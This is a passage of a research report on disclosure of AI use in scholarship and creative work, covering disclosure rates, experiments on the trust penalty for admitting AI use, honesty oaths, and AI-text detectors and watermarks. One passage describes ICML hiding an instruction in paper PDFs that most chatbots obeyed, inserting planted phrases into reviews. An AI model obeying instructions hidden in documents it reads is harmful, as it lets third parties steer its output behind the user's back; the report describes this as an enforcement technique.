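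Mohapatra and Pruthi found the same statement, word for word, in 95 submissions with no authors in common. It said that a chatbot had polished the language but played no part in the ideas, methods or experiments, and that the authors took full responsibility. A detector classed the statement as AI-generated, so the authors may have asked a chatbot to write their disclosures.

The 95 copies make up less than 1% of all the statements, though a search for exact copies misses lightly reworded ones. The statement could also be true of all of those papers, since most authors disclose using AI for polishing. But a reader can't tell whether an author considered how she had used AI or pasted in suitable words. This boilerplate disclosure appeared under a rule that carried a real threat of penalties.

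In some disclosure statements, authors declare that they used no AI. *Who Uses Open-Weight Models?* (2026) reports that a manual check of 150 disclosure statements from scientific papers found such declarations in 11%. The share of ICLR papers with admitted AI use may therefore be somewhat below 64%.

The threat of rejection is only one of several possible reasons why ICLR's figure is so high.

| Papers | Where authors disclose | Share with a disclosure | Share with signs of AI text |
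|---|---|---|---|
| Journals in He and Bu, early 2025 | In the paper | 0.4% | About 17% |
| JAMA Network, autumn 2025 | On the submission form | 6% | Not measured |
| AACR, first half of 2025 | At submission | 9% | 36% (abstracts) |
| EMNLP 2025, accepted papers | In the paper or a checklist | 40% | Not measured |
| ICLR 2026, all submissions | In the paper and on the form | 64% | 39% |

The research field probably matters a great deal. Disclosure rates were much higher at ICLR and EMNLP, a language technology conference, than in the medical journals. Authors at both conferences build or study AI systems and may find it less embarrassing to admit using them. Timing matters too, because the ICLR papers are among the most recent in the table and disclosure has been rising everywhere.

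ICLR's rule was also broader because it covered any use of AI, whereas the guidelines of the association that runs EMNLP make disclosure depend on how new the AI's text or ideas are. An author who used AI only to improve her grammar had to disclose this at ICLR but perhaps not at EMNLP. Finally, ICLR encouraged a separate section for the statement, so an author who saw one in other papers would know that hers was missing. No conference has varied these features one at a time, so the effect of the threat itself is unknown.

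### Authors and reviewers who promised not to use AI

In 2026 two conferences checked promises about AI use against evidence. The first was NeurIPS, another large machine-learning conference, which has a separate track for papers that argue a position. Authors in that track could use AI only for copy-editing and similar small changes. They had to state how they had used it and attest that they had followed the rule.

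The organisers then ran about 970 submissions through a detector. They rejected 178, and for another 123 they asked for evidence, such as earlier drafts, that people had developed the content. They rejected 22 of the 178 because the detector classed at least half of the paper as AI text and the authors had denied using AI or declared nothing.

Around 600 submissions reached that score, and the organisers rejected 156 of them for even higher scores or suspicious submission patterns. If they applied the stricter test to all the rest, only about 5% of the remaining 450 or so had denied AI use or left the question unanswered, so outright denial was rare among authors whose papers were full of AI text. Most admitted to some AI use, and any false statements they made were about how much they had used.

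The organisers also gave authors a reason to declare some AI use, because a paper with a score of 60% survived if its authors had declared some but not if they had declared none. Such a rule discourages lying, but once authors learn of it, it will encourage careful people to declare a little AI use as a precaution.

The second case concerned reviewers at the International Conference on Machine Learning (ICML). Many authors who submit a paper there must review other submissions in return. For 2026, ICML banned some reviewers from using AI at all and let the others use it to understand papers and polish their reviews. Agarwal, Dudik and colleagues explain in *On Violations of LLM Review Policies* that the ban applied only to reviewers who had chosen it or said they would accept either policy.

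ICML's organisers hid an instruction in the PDF of every paper telling any chatbot to include two particular phrases in its review. They drew the phrases at random from a list of 170,000, so a reviewer was extremely unlikely to use both by chance. They found the phrases in 795 reviews by 506 people who had agreed not to use AI, and a human checked each case. Of these people, 398 were reviewing in return for having their own papers considered, and ICML rejected all 497 of those papers.

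*Use and Effects of LLMs in Peer Review* (Kim, Deng and colleagues, 2026) reports that 2,726 reviewers preferred the ban, 8,387 accepted either policy, and ICML imposed the ban on 486 late recruits. Between about 3,200 and 11,600 reviewers were therefore under the ban, and the 506 caught were between 4% and 16% of them. A share near 16% is unlikely, because authors insisted on reviewers under the ban for 29% of papers. If all reviewers had similar workloads, at least 29% of them must have been under the ban, which puts the share caught at 10% or less.

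The hidden phrases caught only reviewers who gave the whole PDF to a chatbot and pasted its answer into their review. A reviewer could avoid detection by deleting the phrases, rewriting the text or asking the chatbot about the paper without copying its reply. Most of the models tested followed the hidden instruction more than 80% of the time, but not always. The technique was also publicly known for almost the whole review period.

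In an anonymous survey afterwards, 22.5% of reviewers under the ban said they had used a chatbot. If that figure is right, the hidden phrases caught between a fifth and a little under half of those who broke the rule. Nearly 20,000 people were involved in reviewing, and the survey had 1,486 responses, including some from senior organisers. Reviewers who broke the rule may have been less willing than others to answer.

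The ban changed behaviour. Kim and colleagues randomly assigned some reviewers and papers to one of the two policies, and a detector classed 52% of reviews under the ban as human-written, compared with 37% under the looser rule. Still, almost half of the reviews by people who had promised to follow the ban showed signs of AI. Detectors often mistake polished human writing for AI text, but the ban also covered polishing with a chatbot.

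ICML's penalty was a form of forfeiture, since people lost papers that had nothing wrong with them. Co-authors who had written no reviews lost their papers too, much as authors lost settlement money when publishers failed to register their books. The 108 violators without a paper at stake lost only their reviews and, in some cases, their place as reviewers.

A single round of punishment can't show how long its effect will last, and older evidence isn't encouraging. Evanko and Di Natale found that AI text in AACR's peer reviews fell in the quarter when AACR banned it, in late 2023, then resumed its steady rise. Authors also adapt to detection. Gray (2025), in *Estimating the prevalence of LLM-assisted text in scholarly writing*, reports that certain words soon became less frequent after researchers publicised them as signs of chatbot prose in the spring of 2024, while less publicised ones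 kept spreading.

### Lying, ignorance and unclear rules

In an April lecture, *AI, medical publishing, trust, and safety*, Perlis (2026) showed a joke pie chart marked "not based on real data". It divided authors who declare nothing into "What is AI?" and "Prevaricating". He left out authors who hadn't used AI and those who thought their use too minor to declare.

Some published papers must lack a statement because their authors didn't know the rule. The journal editors interviewed for *The Blurred Thresholds of AI-Use Disclosure* weren't always sure that authors knew what the journal required, and often found statements incomplete or in the wrong place. *The Presence and Nature of AI-Use Disclosure Statements in Medical Education Journals* found statements in only 51 of 2,046 research articles (2.5%), and nine journals had none. But authors can't claim ignorance when the submission form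 asks them about AI, and neither can reviewers who have agreed to a ban on using it.

An author can misunderstand what a journal is asking her to disclose. Matsubara (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence Use in Medical Writing*, notes that many journals require disclosure when AI is used to "create, review, revise, or edit" text but not when it only checks grammar and spelling. A chatbot that smooths an awkward sentence arguably both edits the text and checks its grammar. Mohapatra and Pruthi found that 35 of the 65 leading computer science conferences they examined had a disclosure policy. The major societies behind many of these conferences had barely changed their policies since 2023, and none specified what details a disclosure statement should contain.

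Researchers also disagree about which uses of AI should be declared. Mohapatra and Pruthi asked 109 of them to rate the need to disclose AI use in 21 tasks, from 1 (no need) to 5 (always necessary). The average was 2.95, close to the midpoint. Generating synthetic data scored 4.02, while editing a paper for readability was among the lowest. Ratings rose by about half a point if AI did most of the work and fell by almost as much if the author did. Respondents volunteered and probably had stronger opinions than most, but a journal that tells authors to "disclose AI use" can expect them to interpret the instruction in many ways.

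ICLR's results suggest that clear rules help. ICLR required authors to declare any AI use, so they had no threshold to interpret, and most disclosed editing, the use that researchers consider least worth mentioning. *Author AI Disclosure*, a reply to a reader by the researchers who counted the JAMA declarations, likewise suggests that the low rates reflect differing views of what authors should disclose.

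Unclear rules can't explain everything, because some people admit to breaking clear ones. The best example is the 22.5% of ICML reviewers who used a chatbot despite the ban. Workload was a common reason, though some reviewers were also unsure what the rules allowed. In a workplace study of 48,340 people, cited by Kim and colleagues, more than half said they had hidden their AI use and presented its output as their own.

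Authors have some reason to fear admitting AI use. At JAMA Network journals, declarations of AI use were more common in manuscripts that were rejected, or withdrawn before review, than in those that were accepted or sent back for revision. AACR's editors also rejected manuscripts with AI text more often, whichever country the authors came from. Weak papers may simply contain more AI text, so neither finding proves that admitting AI use hurt anyone. *Disclosure Bias in AI Reviewers* (2026) cites a study of real peer review in which human reviewers marked weak papers down for AI text but not strong ones. Experiments also find that people have less trust in those who admit to using AI.

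The chance of being caught seems tiny at most journals. Perlis told a reporter that AI use is "absolutely underreported" and that editors "simply have to trust authors to be honest". An author who believes him has no financial reason to disclose if doing so carries even a small penalty, so the few who do are probably acting out of conscience or habit, or because they see no harm in it.

In August 2026 the JAMA Network issued new guidance with a table of acceptable and unacceptable uses of AI, according to NISO (2026), an American standards body for publishing. Its effect will be a rough test of how often researchers fail to declare AI use because the rules are unclear. If that is the main cause, declarations should soon rise well above the 6% of late 2025. Confusion will be a much weaker excuse if they stay close to that level while AI text keeps spreading.

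## Experiments on admitting AI use, honesty statements and labels

Disclosure rates in scientific journals are low, but on their own they can't show whether authors fear admitting AI use or misunderstand the rules. Experiments can separate such causes because researchers randomly assign who appears to have used AI, who signs an honesty statement and which items carry a label. These experiments involve small stakes, so they show the direction of an effect better than its size in a real dispute.

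### What people lose by admitting AI use

Oliver Schilke and Martin Reimann of the University of Arizona ran 13 experiments with more than 5,000 participants. Ober (2025), in *Disclosing AI use can backfire, research shows*, reports that disclosing AI use lowered trust in all of them. Students trusted a professor 16% less when they learned that he graded with AI, investors trusted a firm 18% less when its advertisements disclosed AI use, and clients trusted graphic designers 20% less. Trust still fell when people disclosed that AI had only proofread the work or that a person had checked it. The summary in *Is This Book AI-Generated?* (2026) attributes the loss of trust to a sense that the work was less legitimate.

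*Unspectacular Feed* (2026) notes that Schilke and Reimann found the penalty for disclosing AI use under both voluntary and mandatory disclosure. A law that requires everyone to disclose therefore can't be relied on to remove the penalty. More detailed disclosure may also increase it. In another study the paper cites, news readers said they preferred detailed statements about AI use, but such statements reduced their trust and their subscriptions. The readers also checked sources more often.

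Lost trust matters most to the illustrator if it costs her money. *The AI Penalization Effect* (Kim, Schweitzer and colleagues, 2025) reports 11 studies of pay with 3,846 participants. In the first, 303 people imagined hiring a graphic designer for an advertisement that would take about an hour. They offered $47 on average if nobody mentioned AI and $33 if the designer had asked to use it. This compares admission with silence, the choice a disclosure rule gives our illustrator. In a later study, people offered $54 to a designer helped by another designer, $49 to one who worked alone and $35 to one helped by AI, so they weren't simply penalising help.

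Two of the studies used real money. In one, 505 people each set a bonus for a worker who had written a social media post. The researchers decided at random whether to say that the worker had used AI, regardless of whether this was true. Workers described as AI users got $2.28 on average, 30% less than the $3.27 the others got. In the other study, 140 people divided $1 among four workers and gave the two labelled as AI users 35 cents between them.

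A 30% cut roughly indicates the size of m, the disclosure penalty in the economic model. At that rate, the $1,000 penalty assumed for the illustrator would correspond to a commission of about $3,300. But these participants were strangers judging one short post, while a publisher may know the illustrator's portfolio. Familiarity didn't reduce the penalty in the one study that tested it, where imagined clients paid AI users about a quarter less whether they had worked with the designer for four years or never.

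*Evidence of a social evaluation penalty for using AI* (Reif, Larrick and Soll, 2025) reports four experiments on judgements of competence, with 4,439 people. According to Dolan (2025), in *People who use AI may pay a social price*, 1,215 participants in the second experiment read short descriptions of employees and rated those who got help from AI as lazier, less competent and less diligent than those who got help from a colleague or no help. The employee's age, sex and job made no difference.

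In the first experiment, 497 people imagined using either AI or an ordinary software tool at work. Those who imagined using AI expected colleagues to think less of them and said they would be less likely to tell anyone about it. This experiment comes closest to measuring how the penalty affects disclosure, but participants were only predicting what they would do in an imaginary job.

Patients may react similarly. In *Influence of physician and consumer demographics on AI-use penalties in primary care*, 1,030 people assessed advertisements for fictitious family doctors. They rated doctors who said they used AI as less warm and less competent than those who said they never did, and were less willing to book an appointment with them. The effect was stronger among younger participants, so the penalty may not disappear as a generation raised with AI grows up.

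### Whether exposure costs more than admission

Schilke and Reimann also found that trust fell further when somebody else exposed a person's AI use, for example after running an AI detector, than when the person admitted it. In an article for the University of Arizona, they describe a difficult choice between admitting AI use, which risks a backlash, and staying silent, which risks something worse.

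Suppose exposure would cost the illustrator $2,000 in sales, twice as much as admitting AI use. Under the economic model's partial-loss rule, with a $2,500 fine, she would do better to be honest if the chance of discovery were above 67%. If exposure and admission cost the same, the threshold would be 74%. The extra stigma lowers the threshold a little, but not nearly enough to keep her honest when discovery is unlikely. Even without a legal benefit or fine, she would do better to admit AI use only if the chance of exposure were above 50%.

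### When the penalty shrinks

Some experiments keep the work identical and change only what people believe about its maker. *Is This Book AI-Generated?* describes one in which 565 participants gave lower ratings for beauty, novelty and meaning to paintings presented as AI-generated than to the same paintings presented as human-made. In *Me vs. the machine?*, people who knew that ChatGPT had written a piece of advice rated it less effective and less authentic than did people who thought another online worker had written it.

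Todasco and Cesare (*Know Your Author*, 2026) found no such penalty for short fiction. They gave 254 people a story of about 200 words, labelled as human-written or AI-written, or with no author line. The labels had no reliable effect on how creative, enjoyable or original readers found the story, although a sample of this size could miss a modest effect. But readers thought the story had taken far longer to write when it was labelled as human-written. A client who pays partly for effort might pay less for AI work that she enjoys just as much.

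How harshly people judge AI use depends a good deal on the task. In the fourth experiment by Reif and colleagues, 1,006 people judged candidates for manual tasks, such as handwriting notes, or digital ones, such as sending personalised emails. The penalty for using AI disappeared for digital tasks that suited it. The University of Kent's *Negative perceptions of outsourcing to artificial intelligence* reports that people thought less of someone who used AI to write personal messages, even if that person was open about it, but minded much less about AI for coding or scheduling. This puts the illustrator at a disadvantage, because she is asked under copyright law to declare creative material, and audiences seem likely to care most about who did creative work.

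Evidence is mixed on whether people familiar with AI judge its users less harshly. Reif and colleagues found that frequent AI users were less likely to see other users as lazy and tended to prefer hiring candidates who used AI daily. But Schilke and Reimann found that disclosing AI use reduced trust even among people who knew AI well and used it often.

Explaining generative AI to readers can also reduce the effect of a label. In mid-2024 Wang, Sturgis and de Kadt (2025), in *AI labeling reduces the perceived accuracy of online content*, showed a representative sample of 3,861 British adults a news article on a proposal to pay everyone a basic income. A note saying that ChatGPT had generated the article lowered its perceived accuracy by 0.16 points on a five-point scale. Half of the participants had first read a short explanation of what generative AI does and how newsrooms use it. The results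 imply that the label lowered perceived accuracy by about 0.08 points among these participants and 0.24 among the rest. The label did not change support for the policy.

Contracts also offer some protection. In one of the pay studies, people set a bonus for a web designer after learning either that the company customarily paid $100 for such work or that the designer's contract specified $100. Participants thought a designer who used AI deserved less credit, and that belief cut the bonus by about $27 when $100 was only customary and by about $17 when it was in the contract. An illustrator who gets her fee in writing before she mentions AI should therefore lose less, though a client who feels misled might not hire her again.

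### A study in which disclosure raised trust

Akpinar, Avula and colleagues (2026) found nearly the opposite in *LLM or Human?*, a study of 69 people experienced in machine learning. Each read three abstracts of research papers: one written by the paper's authors, one edited by a chatbot and one written by a chatbot from the full paper. Half of the readers knew which was which, and the other half had to guess. The table gives their average trust on a scale from −2 to 2.

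| Abstract | Readers who had to guess | Readers who knew |
|---|---|---|
| Written by the authors | 0.38 | 0.78 |
| Written by the authors, edited by AI | 0.28 | 0.83 |
| Written entirely by AI | 0.51 | 0.54 |

The researchers conclude that disclosure raised trust in all three kinds of abstract, but the gain for entirely AI-written ones was only 0.03, too small to be meaningful in a sample this size. The gains were large for abstracts that people had written, with or without AI editing. Readers who had to guess whether AI was used looked for signs of a chatbot, while readers who were told paid more attention to the research. Readers who were told also chose the AI-edited version as their favourite 55% of the time, whereas those who had to guess had no clear favourite.

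All of these readers had used chatbots, and many thought authors should always disclose AI use. They also learned who wrote each abstract from the researchers, whom they had no reason to doubt, rather than from an author with something to gain. This fits the high disclosure rate at the machine learning conference ICLR.

People outside the field may be less forgiving. *When disclosure rules are not enough* (Mirończuk, 2026) cites an experiment in which 402 Americans judged a researcher who delegated part of a project either to a chatbot or to a doctoral student. They considered delegating to the chatbot less acceptable and had less trust in the researcher who did so to oversee future projects. Participants didn't learn whether the researcher had checked the result, so a fuller statement might have reassured them.

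### Whether signed promises make people honest

An inexpensive way to discourage false declarations would be to have applicants sign a promise to tell the truth. The best-known support for the idea was a 2012 paper by Lisa Shu and four colleagues on where the signature should go. *Please be Honest and Provide Evidence*, an article on insurance fraud, summarises the findings. Drivers who signed a promise before filling in a form reported driving more miles, which meant a higher premium, than drivers who signed afterwards. In a laboratory version, people who signed first claimed less for travel expenses.

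*Signing at the beginning versus at the end does not decrease dishonesty* (Kristal, Whillans and colleagues, 2020) reports five related experiments that found no effect from signing at the beginning rather than the end. The team then repeated the original laboratory experiment with a much larger sample and again found no effect. All five researchers who wrote the 2012 paper took part in this work. In 2021 outside researchers showed that the 2012 paper's mileage data were fabricated, and the journal retracted it.

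Small studies had made the idea look better supported than it was. In the laboratory study *Collective Honesty?*, 2 of the 20 people who signed at the top of a form overstated how many puzzles they had solved, compared with 9 of the 23 who signed nothing. If one more person who signed had overstated their score, the difference would not have been statistically significant. Comparing signing with not signing also doesn't show whether it matters where people sign.

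The evidence on honesty oaths is somewhat better. *Commitment to honesty oaths decreases dishonesty* covers seven large studies with plans registered in advance. It concludes that honesty oaths might reduce dishonesty, especially when people aren't working together, but that the effect is small. It also warns that effects in dishonesty research are probably smaller than psychologists have reported in recent decades.

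In the largest test of honesty oaths, *Effectiveness of ex ante honesty oaths in reducing dishonesty depends on content* (*Nature Human Behaviour*), Janis Zickfeld and colleagues tried 21 oaths on 21,506 people in Britain and the United States, who played a game in which they could earn more by evading tax. Ten oaths raised tax compliance by 4.5 to 8.5 percentage points, and the best nearly halved evasion. The other eleven had no clear effect. Experts were poor at predicting which oaths would work best.

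Oaths that spelled out what counted as honest behaviour tended to work better. American copyright applicants already certify that their answers are correct, but that is a general promise, the weaker kind. A specific one, such as "AI did not generate any part of this picture that I claim as mine", would also make it harder for applicants to claim they misunderstood.

An oath makes lying feel worse, whether or not anybody finds out. If breaking a promise felt as bad to the illustrator as losing $500, the chance of discovery needed to keep her honest under forfeiture would fall from 56% to 52%. That reduction is worth adding a sentence to a form, but an oath can't make up for weak detection.

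### How people read silence

In theory, people can't hide bad information by staying silent, because buyers assume the worst. Ginger Jin, Michael Luca and Daniel Martin tested this in *Is No News (Perceived As) Bad News?* (2021). One player saw a secret number from 1 to 5 and could show it to a second player or hide it, but couldn't lie about it. The second player then guessed the number. The first player earned more when the guess was higher, and the second earned more when it was more accurate.

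If both players reasoned perfectly, only someone with a 1 would hide the number. In practice, players showed high numbers and hid low ones, and many guessers were not suspicious enough of hidden numbers. Those who hid numbers anticipated this quite accurately, so they benefited from hiding them. Guessers did better when they repeatedly learned the true number after guessing. A publisher buying illustrations almost never learns afterwards which pictures contained AI material. Its problem is also harder because an illustrator can lie as well as stay silent.

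*Beauty Is Human* (2026) found that people who saw art without labels tended to credit the pictures they liked to humans, whether or not a human had made them. The study can't establish whether people liked a picture because they thought a human had made it or the reverse. Either way, an illustrator whose AI-generated picture of a forest looks beautiful gains more by leaving the disclosure box blank than one whose picture looks odd.

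Labelling some items can also change how people judge the unlabelled ones. *EEG and Eye-Tracking Evidence That AI Disclosure Shapes Face Evaluation* (2026) describes earlier work on the "implied truth effect". When some posts carry a warning that their content is disputed, people find the posts without one more believable, and explaining the labelling policy doesn't prevent this.

Höltervennhoff, Ricker and colleagues (2025), in *That's another doom I haven't thought about*, tested whether AI labels do the same. They showed 1,354 people in the United States and the European Union social media posts that made true or false claims, each with a human-made or AI-generated image. One group saw no labels, one saw a label on every AI image, and one saw posts with some labels missing or wrong. The labels slightly helped people reject false claims that came with AI images. When the image had a label,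 85% judged the false claim correctly, compared with 82% when it didn't.

The labels had two side effects. People who saw them were more likely to believe false claims illustrated with human-made images, and more likely to doubt true claims illustrated with labelled AI images. Overall they were slightly worse at telling true claims from false ones, scoring 0.41 on a measure where zero means guessing, compared with 0.47 for people who saw no labels. Many participants seem to have taken a label to mean that the claim was false and no label to mean that it was true.

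If buyers read labels on pictures in the same way, every honest disclosure makes an undisclosed AI picture seem a little more likely to be human-made. The economic model predicts the same problem, because lying earns the most when nearly everyone else is honest. But participants in this study judged news claims and bought nothing, so the study supports the prediction only indirectly.

Honest people may also fare worst when only some of the material around them involves AI. *EEG and Eye-Tracking Evidence That AI Disclosure Shapes Face Evaluation* cites an experiment with identical Airbnb host profiles, all written by people. Readers had less trust in the profiles they took to be AI-written, but only if they believed they were seeing a mix of human and AI profiles. The penalty may therefore shrink once people expect AI everywhere, as the economic model predicts.

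### From experiments to legal claims

None of these experiments made a legal right or a payment depend on disclosing AI use. The pay studies varied what workers received for using AI, and the oath studies tempted people to lie about other things, so they measure only parts of the choice that a disclosure condition creates. A direct test would pay people to write advertisements with software that records their AI use, offer a bonus to those who declare it, and vary the size of the bonus and the chance of an audit. Researchers could use the software's record to count false declarations, which a copyright office can't do.

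The experiments also didn't measure a, the share of legal protection lost by admitting AI use, which accounted for most of what the illustrator would lose by being honest. The results apply more directly to journals and Steam, where people who disclose AI use usually keep the whole benefit and lose only standing or sales. They apply least to information that only an examiner reads.

Companies may respond to oaths differently from individuals. In *Can We Commit Future Managers to Honesty?*, management students sent messages to another player and could profit by lying. The share of dishonest messages fell from 56% to 41% when students were offered a truth-telling oath, though the statistical evidence for this drop was weak. The oath more than halved lies that hurt the other player but did much less to reduce lies that benefited both. An oath may therefore do little to stop an illustrator and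 her publisher from hiding that the forest was AI-generated, since both can gain from the lie while competitors and the public are harmed.

Repeated work for the same client could strengthen honesty. Suppose the illustrator expects ten equal commissions from one client, who would pay 30% less for each if she admitted using AI and would stop hiring her on discovering that she had hidden it. If she keeps whatever she has already earned, hiding AI use earns her more only if the chance of discovery on each job is below about 8%, far lower than the 50% in the one-off example above. This result depends on the client leaving, which none of the experiments tested, and on her having a regular client to lose. Someone who sells single pictures to strangers has much less reason to be honest.

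## Whether false declarations can be detected and punished

Since 2023, a large American master's programme in public policy has made applicants sign a statement that they did not use generative AI, but the admissions office did not check their essays with detection software. Isley, Gaebler and Goel (2026) later ran such software on the essays for *AI-written admissions essays are widespread but penalized*. It classified at least one essay as mainly AI-written for 56% of the 2025 applicants, compared with 0.8% of those who applied before ChatGPT. Applicants had signed a clear rule, so confusion can't explain much of this.

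Someone who wants to punish a false declaration has to suspect it and then prove it. Four kinds of evidence can help: detectors, watermarks, signed provenance records and traces of how the person worked.

### Detectors

Some text detectors measure how predictable each word is, because chatbots tend to choose likely words. Others learn from large collections of human and AI writing. Both kinds produce a score and report AI use when it passes a threshold that somebody has chosen. *The Misclassification of Autistic Writing as AI-Generated* (2026) points out that a detector, unlike plagiarism software, cannot cite evidence for its result. An author accused on the basis of a score therefore has no source text to check.

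Commercial detectors now do well on text that is entirely human or entirely AI. Saha, Juneja and colleagues (2026), in *Policies Permitting LLM Use for Polishing Peer Reviews Are Currently Not Enforceable*, tested two, Pangram and GPTZero, on reviews of scientific papers. Pangram recognised 98% of the reviews written entirely by a chatbot, and GPTZero recognised 96%. Pangram flagged none of the human reviews and GPTZero flagged 1%, but those reviews were already public, so both companies may have trained their software on them.

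Most detection problems involve work that combines human and AI writing. When a chatbot only polished the grammar and flow of human reviews, each detector labelled about 3% of them "AI" rather than "mixed". Machine translation caused similar errors. Karr, Khvatskii and colleagues (2026), in *Why AI Detection Fails for Academic Integrity*, had a chatbot improve the prose of 642 published abstracts, and the same two detectors flagged between 38% and 80% of the results. The two studies don't contradict each other, because these rewrites went further than polishing and Karr and colleagues counted any score of at least 0.5 as a flag. Together, the studies show that a flag is a poor measure of how much of the work the AI did.

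The studies got different results on how well software can disguise AI text from detectors. In Karr and colleagues' test, fewer than 4% of AI rewrites were still flagged after being disguised, but in Saha and colleagues' test the detectors still reported some AI in 93% and 87% of the disguised reviews.

Detectors also become less reliable as new AI models appear. Nakajima and Mizuno (2026), in *Large Language Model Turnover Undermines Screening for Artificial Intelligence-Assisted Scientific Writing*, took 4,000 abstracts published before ChatGPT and had 23 AI models reduce each one to its key points and rewrite it from those points. The detector Pangram wrongly flagged only one of 5,000 human abstracts. It missed 6.5% of the rewrites by the model it recognised best, but 80% of those by the newest model, Meta's Muse-Glimmer. Pangram's maker retired the tested version within weeks.

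Nakajima and Mizuno also trained their own detectors. One trained on Meta's earlier models caught 3.8% of Muse-Glimmer's rewrites. Running 23 detectors together, one for each model, caught nearly all the rewrites but also flagged one in eight human abstracts. A single detector trained on all 23 models kept false flags below 1% but missed a third of Muse-Glimmer's rewrites.

Detectors trained on newer models can also miss text from older ones, which matters more for copyright. Detectors trained on the three latest OpenAI models caught at most 0.2% of the rewrites by GPT-4, a 2023 model. Copyright disputes often start years after registration, so a defendant in 2033 who doubts a declaration from 2023 would need software that still recognises text from 2023 chatbots.

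A second detector may not settle a dispute. *AI use in American newspapers is widespread, uneven, and rarely disclosed* (2025) reports that GPTZero labelled as human 108 of 500 articles that Pangram had labelled AI. Detectors also perform worse outside English. *The uneven rise of AI-generated web content* (2026) reports that a later version of Pangram wrongly flagged only 2 of 20,100 web pages, but caught 71% of the machine-written text in non-English tests.

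AI use is even harder to detect in images. *WildAIGC-Bench* (Yu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) tested detectors on 600 AI-made or AI-edited images that had circulated online, along with 638 genuine photographs. Ten specialised detectors caught between 16% and 38% of the AI images and wrongly flagged between 2% and 26% of the photographs. Gemini 3.8 Flash, a general-purpose AI model, did best, catching 60% and wrongly flagging 1.6%. Most detectors missed small edits, such as two parked vehicles erased from a photograph, the kind of change an illustrator makes when she lets AI fill in one corner. The test excluded obviously stylised art, so the results don't show how well the detectors would work on her cartoon forest.

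### Who gets wrongly flagged

*Computational Approaches to Understanding Large Language Model Impact on Writing* (2025) describes the best-known finding on detector bias, from 2023. Seven detectors wrongly flagged more than half of a set of English-test essays by non-native speakers as AI-written, but made almost no mistakes on essays by American eighth-graders. Writers with a smaller vocabulary choose more predictable words, which these detectors treated as a sign of AI.

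More recent results depend on the detector. Park, Jeong and Kim (2026), in *Style as a Confound*, ran 13 freely available detectors on manuscripts that non-native speakers had sent to a human editing service. The detectors wrongly flagged between 0% and 100% of the manuscripts from before ChatGPT. Editing by a native speaker raised one detector's false flags from 25% to 32% and cut another's from 17% to 8%. Hiring a human editor could therefore make an author look more likely to have used AI.

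Isley and colleagues, using a commercial detector, found no higher rate of false positives among international applicants. The bias against non-native writers does not necessarily carry over to languages other than English, since *Different Time, Different Language* (2026) found that non-native speakers of Czech wrote less predictably than native speakers. The evidence that detectors misjudge autistic writers is so far anecdotal.

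Even an unbiased detector would affect some groups more than others. The software flagged 69% of international applicants in 2025 and 39% of domestic ones, probably because more of the international applicants used AI. If a registry checked only English text, a rule that applied equally to everyone would mostly affect people writing in their second language.

### What a flag is worth to a registry

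Suppose a copyright office runs a detector on all of its 500,000 applications a year. The detector catches 90% of the applicants who hide AI use and wrongly flags 1% of the other applicants.

| | 20% hide AI use | 1% hide AI use |
|---|---|---|
| People hiding AI use | 100,000 | 5,000 |
| Correctly flagged | 90,000 | 4,500 |
| Honest people wrongly flagged | 4,000 | 4,950 |
| Share of flags that are right | 96% | 48% |

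The same detector's flags are thus nearly always right in one case and usually wrong in the other, and the office doesn't know which case it is in. If the rule succeeds and most applicants become honest, each flag becomes weaker evidence of a lie.

If the office refused registration on a flag alone, it would turn away at least 4,000 honest people a year in either case. Permitted AI use makes this worse. Suppose that, in the second case, 100,000 of the honest applicants had a chatbot polish their writing in ways they didn't have to declare, and the detector flags 3% of them. It would then wrongly flag 6,950 people in total, and only 39% of its flags would be right.

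A more cautious detector avoids most of these errors but misses more lies. With Pangram's error rate in Nakajima and Mizuno's test, the office would wrongly flag about 100 people a year. But if all 5,000 people hiding AI use had the newest model, it would catch only about 1,000 of them, and about 91% of its flags would be right. The test found one error in 5,000 abstracts, so the true error rate could be 0.11%, which would lower that share to 65%.

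A flag is therefore a reasonable ground for writing to an applicant but a poor one for refusing the application. Even writing to applicants would be a lot of work, since in the first case the office would have to send about 375 letters every working day.

### Watermarks

One way to watermark text is to use a secret rule that splits the vocabulary into two lists before each word, then make the AI model more likely to choose words from the first list. A checker who knows the rule counts the words from that list. Someone writing without AI should use only as many of them as chance predicts, so the checker can in principle choose the false positive rate in advance.

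*Are AI Watermarks Valid?* (2026) tested several text watermarks on human writing, with thresholds meant to allow 1% false positives. Most had false positive rates between 1.0% and 1.2%, but one setting of SynthID, Google's system, wrongly flagged 11% of a collection of company emails, 20% of European Parliament proceedings and 34% of computer code.

Watermarked text is hard to recognise once people have reworded it. Tamim and Khan (2026), in *AI Watermark Evidence Fails Forensic Readiness*, tested three watermarking methods on 30 texts each. The detectors missed between 70% and 83% of the unaltered texts, and paraphrasing removed nearly all of the marks they had found. The test was small and used an open-source copy of SynthID, not Google's own system. An earlier study cited in the paper found that SynthID caught 99.8% of unaltered text and about 50% after moderate paraphrasing. *VOW* (2026)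 reports that none of the marks it tested stayed reliably detectable after a chatbot reworded the text. Translation replaces every word, so it should do at least as much damage.

Tamim and Khan checked these results against the five tests American federal judges use for scientific evidence, one of which is whether a technique has a known error rate. None of the three methods met more than two. A defendant who relied on a text watermark to prove a false declaration would probably face a long argument over whether the court could admit the watermark as evidence.

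Watermarks in images, audio and video are more dependable, according to *Media Integrity and Authentication*, a Microsoft study by Young, Vaughan and colleagues (2026), but they identify only the output of companies that add them. *Adoption of Watermarking Measures for AI-Generated content* (2025) found adequate watermarking in 38% of 50 widely used image generators, though the survey was done before the EU's duty to mark output took effect. Google opened its checker to the public in 2026, but a clean result doesn't prove that a person made the file, as Rijo (2026) notes in *Google's SynthID Detector gains public access and covers 4 companies*.

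A positive result can also be wrong. In October 2026 the British fact-checking charity Full Fact (2026) reported that Google's tool had found signs of AI in five images shared by politicians, although the people who posted them denied using AI. Google then updated the tool. Young and colleagues warn that people can also deliberately make genuine material look AI-made, which would help a defendant discredit an honest owner.

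### Signed provenance records

A watermark identifies AI output, but a provenance record can also document human work. Under the main industry standard, C2PA, a camera or drawing program attaches a signed list of statements about where a file came from and how someone edited it. If anyone changes the list, the signature no longer matches.

The signature protects the list but doesn't guarantee that it is true. *Verifying Provenance of Digital Media* (2026) stresses that C2PA's designers never meant it to establish authenticity, and *Trustworthy synthetic visual media* (2026) adds that checking a signature can't reveal events that nobody recorded. If the illustrator generated the forest in one program and pasted it into another, the record might show only that she imported a picture.

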